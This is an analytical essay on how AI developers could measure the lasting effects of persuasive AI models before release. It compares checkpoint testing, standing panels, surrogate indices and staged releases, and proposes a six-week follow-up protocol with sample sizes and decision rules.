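Adding a follow-up to the same experiment wouldn't have been enough to settle the ranking. If a third of each effect remained, the gap between Claude and Grok on the minimum wage would shrink from 6 points to 2. Detecting a gap a third as large takes about nine times as many people, even if answers are no noisier a month later.

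### Models arrive faster than follow-ups

The benchmark also shows how quickly results go out of date. Chen and colleagues began testing in August 2025, and newer models appeared so soon that the team ran the second experiment in November. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 later that month, too late to be included.

Releases are now even closer together. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists reports on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon dated 17 and 18 November 2026. Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A study with a four-week follow-up takes about six weeks, including the conversations and the analysis. If Google had tested its four models one after another, the tests would have taken about 24 weeks.

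However, tests of several models can overlap, because most of a follow-up is waiting. The difficulty is getting each result before the model's release date, and developers have several ways to do that.

#### Start with an earlier version

A developer can hold the conversations with a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from before training has finished, so that the four-week results are available by the time the final model is ready. This measures a real delayed effect, but only for the checkpoint. Later training often changes how a model talks to people, and Gausen reports that such training made small, freely available models as persuasive as the leading ones. The developer therefore needs a short test of both versions' immediate effects before release. If the final model is clearly more persuasive, the checkpoint's follow-up may understate the final model's lasting effect. Even if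 the two match, the developer still has to assume that their effects last equally well.

#### Keep a standing panel

A standing panel is a large group of people who have agreed to take part in repeated studies. A random sample of them talks to each new model, and the developer randomly assigns when each person answers the follow-up. The developer saves recruitment time, already knows roughly how many people return, and can compare models tested on the same population. After a year, the developer would have measured the lasting effects of many models.

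But a panel doesn't shorten the four-week wait. Its members also become practised at talking to persuasive AIs, and if someone discusses the same policy with two models in one year, researchers can't separate the models' effects. Each person should therefore discuss an issue only once, and the panel needs a steady supply of new members so that researchers can check whether experienced members respond differently.

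#### Borrow retention from earlier models

If earlier models retained 36% of their effect after a month and a new model has an immediate effect of 14 points, its predicted effect after a month is 0.36 × 14, or about 5 points. This prediction takes no extra time, but it assumes that the new model's effect fades at the same rate as earlier models' effects did, on the same issues and among similar people.

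Say that retention differs between models with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error of the prediction is then approximately

$$\sqrt{R^2\,SE_1^2 + E_1^2\,(0.1)^2}$$

where *R* is the average retention ratio of earlier models, *E*<sub>1</sub> is the new model's immediate effect, and *SE*<sub>1</sub> is its standard error. With a standard error of 1 point for the immediate effect, the 95% interval for the prediction runs from about 2 to 8 points. Measuring the immediate effect perfectly would hardly narrow it, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from how much models differ in retention. The only way to learn that is to follow up many models, and existing follow-ups differ too much in topic and method to supply the figure.

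#### Predict the delayed outcome

Economists face a similar problem when estimating a programme's effect on earnings over a decade. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines several early outcomes into one prediction of the later one. In a Californian job-training programme, employment over the first six quarters was enough to predict the average effect over nine years.

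For AI persuasion, the early outcomes, or surrogates, could include the immediate rating, how certain people say they are, and how many of the AI's arguments they can recall. Researchers first use completed follow-ups to work out the average later rating among people with given surrogates *s* and a given baseline *t*<sub>0</sub>:

$$h(s, t_0) = \text{average } t_2 \text{ among past participants with } s \text{ and } t_0$$

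They then run only the first session with the new model, use *h* to predict everyone's later rating, and subtract the control group's average prediction from the treated group's. The result estimates the delayed effect if three things are true:

- Chance decides who talks to the persuasive model.
- The conversation affects the later rating only through the surrogates (the surrogacy assumption).
- The surrogates predict later ratings in the new experiment as they did in the old ones (comparability).

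Random assignment satisfies the first assumption. The surrogacy assumption fails if two models move the rating equally far but one does it with facts that people remember and the other with flattery whose effect fades. Comparability could fail if a new model retains past conversations and brings the subject up again a week later, which older models in the data never did.

A developer could also accidentally make immediate persuasion scores a worse predictor of lasting effects. If it trains a model to score low on immediate persuasion, the model might learn to end every argument with a disclaimer. People would then change their ratings less right after the conversation, but they might remember the arguments after forgetting the disclaimer.

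Gausen describes a month-long trial in which 3,500 people talked to AIs that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. Emotional conversations improved people's mood immediately but brought no lasting psychological or social benefit, so a prediction based on mood right after a conversation would probably have been too optimistic.

Measurement error can also make *h* overestimate how much of an effect lasts, just as it inflates the persistence coefficient. If researchers fit *h* to ratings from people nobody had persuaded, it could predict that almost half of a new model's immediate effect will last, even if the true effect disappears overnight.

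A high correlation between people's early and late scores is therefore weak support for this method. *When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) studied 120 people up to a week after manipulative AI messages and found a correlation of 0.80 between immediate vulnerability and persistence. But the persistence score comes from a mathematical model of how influence spreads and fades. The score was 0.32 for neutral messages, more than half the 0.61 for messages that appealed to authority, which means that much of it is unrelated to manipulation.

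Predicting from randomised effects would be safer. Each past experiment would supply one immediate effect and one delayed effect, and researchers would test how well the first predicts the second in models left out of the calculation. This might take 20 or more comparable experiments, which is another reason to start a standing panel. Until then, a surrogate index is better used to decide which models need a full follow-up than to replace the follow-up.

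#### Release in stages

A developer can get delayed results for the actual product by giving a few thousand people access and waiting for the follow-up before opening the model to everyone. Google's framework already allows part of this. The company may skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers, if its reviewers accept the remaining risk. Google also uses what it learns after release to update its risk assessments.

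Early users aren't typical of the public, so the follow-up should still recruit ordinary people and randomly assign their conversations. A staged release also exposes some users to the model before the follow-up results are available. It works only if the developer can withdraw the model, which is impossible once people have downloaded its weights (the numbers that make up the model).

### A six-week protocol

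These options work best together. In the protocol below, the developer tests a checkpoint on a standing panel, decides on general release after four weeks of follow-up, and continues the follow-up to twelve weeks.

The study has three equal groups. One talks to the new model and another to a reference model, with both models instructed to persuade. The third talks to the new model about an unrelated topic. The reference should be a model whose weights the developer can keep unchanged for years, so that a rise in persuasiveness across several releases can be detected. If each new model were compared with the one before it, every release could be slightly more persuasive than the last and still pass.

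Researchers also randomly assign the contested policy each person discusses and the side the AI takes. Participants learn from the consent form that an AI may try to persuade them, and the study doesn't deliberately give anyone a false belief that would need correcting before the follow-up. Researchers should still check the transcripts and correct any evidence the models invent.

Everyone rates the policy before the conversation, a random half rates it again immediately afterwards, and everyone answers one follow-up at a randomly assigned delay:

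| Delay | People per group | Expected to return | Difference between models the test can reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 600 | 540 | 3 points |
| 4 weeks | 1,500 | 1,260 | 2 points |
| 12 weeks | 1,800 | 1,260 | 2 points |

The return rates of 90%, 84% and 70% are assumptions. The detectable differences come from the sample-size formula given earlier, using a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.7 with the baseline. The three groups need 11,700 people in total, not many more than the 10,101 in Google DeepMind's evaluation. Paying participants £12 an hour for a 20-minute first session and a five-minute follow-up would cost just under £60,000 in total.

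Before the first conversation, the researchers preregister one main result, which is the difference between the new model and the reference after four weeks, adjusted for baseline rating and policy. They also preregister how they will handle people who don't return. The secondary results are those at one and twelve weeks, the retention ratios, and the comparison between people who did and didn't give an immediate rating.

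The decision rule needs a margin, the largest increase in lasting persuasion that the developer will accept. Two points is used here. That is a judgement about acceptable risk, and a strict one should take into account that about 3 to 4 points of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. With 1,260 people returning in each group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.4 points either side of the estimate, which leads to three possible decisions:

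| Estimated difference after 4 weeks | Confidence interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 points | Entirely below 2 | General release can go ahead |
| 0.6 to 3.4 points | Includes 2 | Limited release while researchers test more people |
| Above 3.4 points | Entirely above 2 | No release until the developer has reduced the effect and retested |

If the new model's lasting effect is the same as the reference's, it has an 80% chance of passing the first time. If it is truly 2 points more persuasive, it has a 2.5% chance.

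A separate one-session test measures immediate action. About 1,320 people per model decide, right after a persuasive conversation, whether to give some of a real bonus to a charity. If around 30% give, this sample is large enough to detect a difference of 5 percentage points between the models. The developer sets a margin for this test too, and a model that exceeds it fails even if its effect on beliefs fades within a week.

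| Week | Step |
|---|---|
| Before week 0 | Preregister the analysis and choose a checkpoint |
| 0 to 1 | Hold all conversations and run the one-session test |
| 1 to 2 | Collect the one-week follow-ups |
| 4 to 5 | Collect the four-week follow-ups and compare the checkpoint with the final model |
| 6 | Apply the decision rule |
| 12 to 13 | Collect the twelve-week follow-ups |
| 14 | Review the release and add the results to the data on earlier models |

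In the comparison during weeks 4 and 5, 600 new people talk to each version and rate the policy immediately afterward. Ratings taken minutes apart are more closely correlated than ratings taken weeks apart. If the correlation is 0.9 instead of 0.7, this test can reliably detect a difference of about 1.8 points. If the final model is more persuasive than the checkpoint by more than the developer will accept, it needs its own follow-up.

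A company that releases a model every two weeks won't put each one through the full protocol. Google fully reassesses a later version only if it has meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the earlier safety case. A developer could likewise give smaller updates only the immediate comparison, provided it adds up the small changes instead of judging each one separately.

The result also applies only to the situation tested. Akbulut and colleagues found significant differences between India and the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, and results in one domain did not predict those in another. Passing a test on British policies is therefore weak evidence of how the model would influence an Indian patient choosing a treatment. Developers would need to repeat the protocol for the most dangerous uses, and tests on health would mostly have to use harmless or fictional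 choices.

### Is the immediate effect enough?

There is a good case for skipping delayed measurement before release. Persuasion usually fades, so the lasting effect should be no larger than the immediate one. If a model moves people by only 2 points right after a conversation, it will probably move them by less in a month, and a developer that finds the immediate effect acceptable has no reason to wait for a follow-up. The evidence so far supports this for single conversations, since none of the follow-ups of AI conversations found a later effect clearly larger than the immediate one.

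The argument is only useful when the immediate effect is small, and for current models it often isn't. AI moved policy attitudes by 12.9 points in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and leading models raised belief in conspiracy theories by 16 to 23 points in the experiments by Costello and colleagues. If a developer set the limit at 5 points, all of these models would fail. The developer could reply that most of the effect will fade, but would need a follow-up to show that.

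Although sleeper effects are the most obvious way for the limit to fail, they are probably the least important, because they occur only under particular conditions. Developers should take them seriously if they rely on a warning label to bring a model under the limit, because an immediate test would measure the effect while the warning is still fresh in participants' minds. Otherwise, an immediate test is unlikely to miss much because of sleeper effects.

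Repeated use is a bigger gap in the argument. An upper limit for one conversation isn't an upper limit for fifty, because the effects may add up. Gausen says influence accumulates with repeated exposure, but the trials by Velez and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues leave that in doubt. The six-week protocol can't settle this either, since each participant has only one persuasive conversation, but it does provide the retention data needed to judge whether a longer trial is worthwhile.

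An upper limit on the lasting effect also does not show which of two models is safer. A developer choosing between versions with immediate effects of 10 and 13 points would pick the first. But if the first retains half of its effect and the second a quarter, the first has a lasting effect of 5 points and the second only about 3. No published follow-up has been large enough to compare retention between AI models, so nobody has yet shown that their ranking changes in this way.

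The immediate effect is the right measure for harms that happen at once, and a delayed measure would be falsely reassuring. In the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the follow-up detected no remaining effect, but the charity still had the money from the first decision. If the recipient had been a fraudster, participants would not have got their money back when their enthusiasm faded.

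Voting is an intermediate case. A conversation on the way to the polling station can change a vote even if its effect lasts only an hour, but one held six weeks earlier matters only if some of its effect lasts until election day. A developer worried about elections therefore needs to measure both immediate and delayed effects, and should apply the limit on immediate effects to the last days of a campaign even if the four-week result is close to zero.
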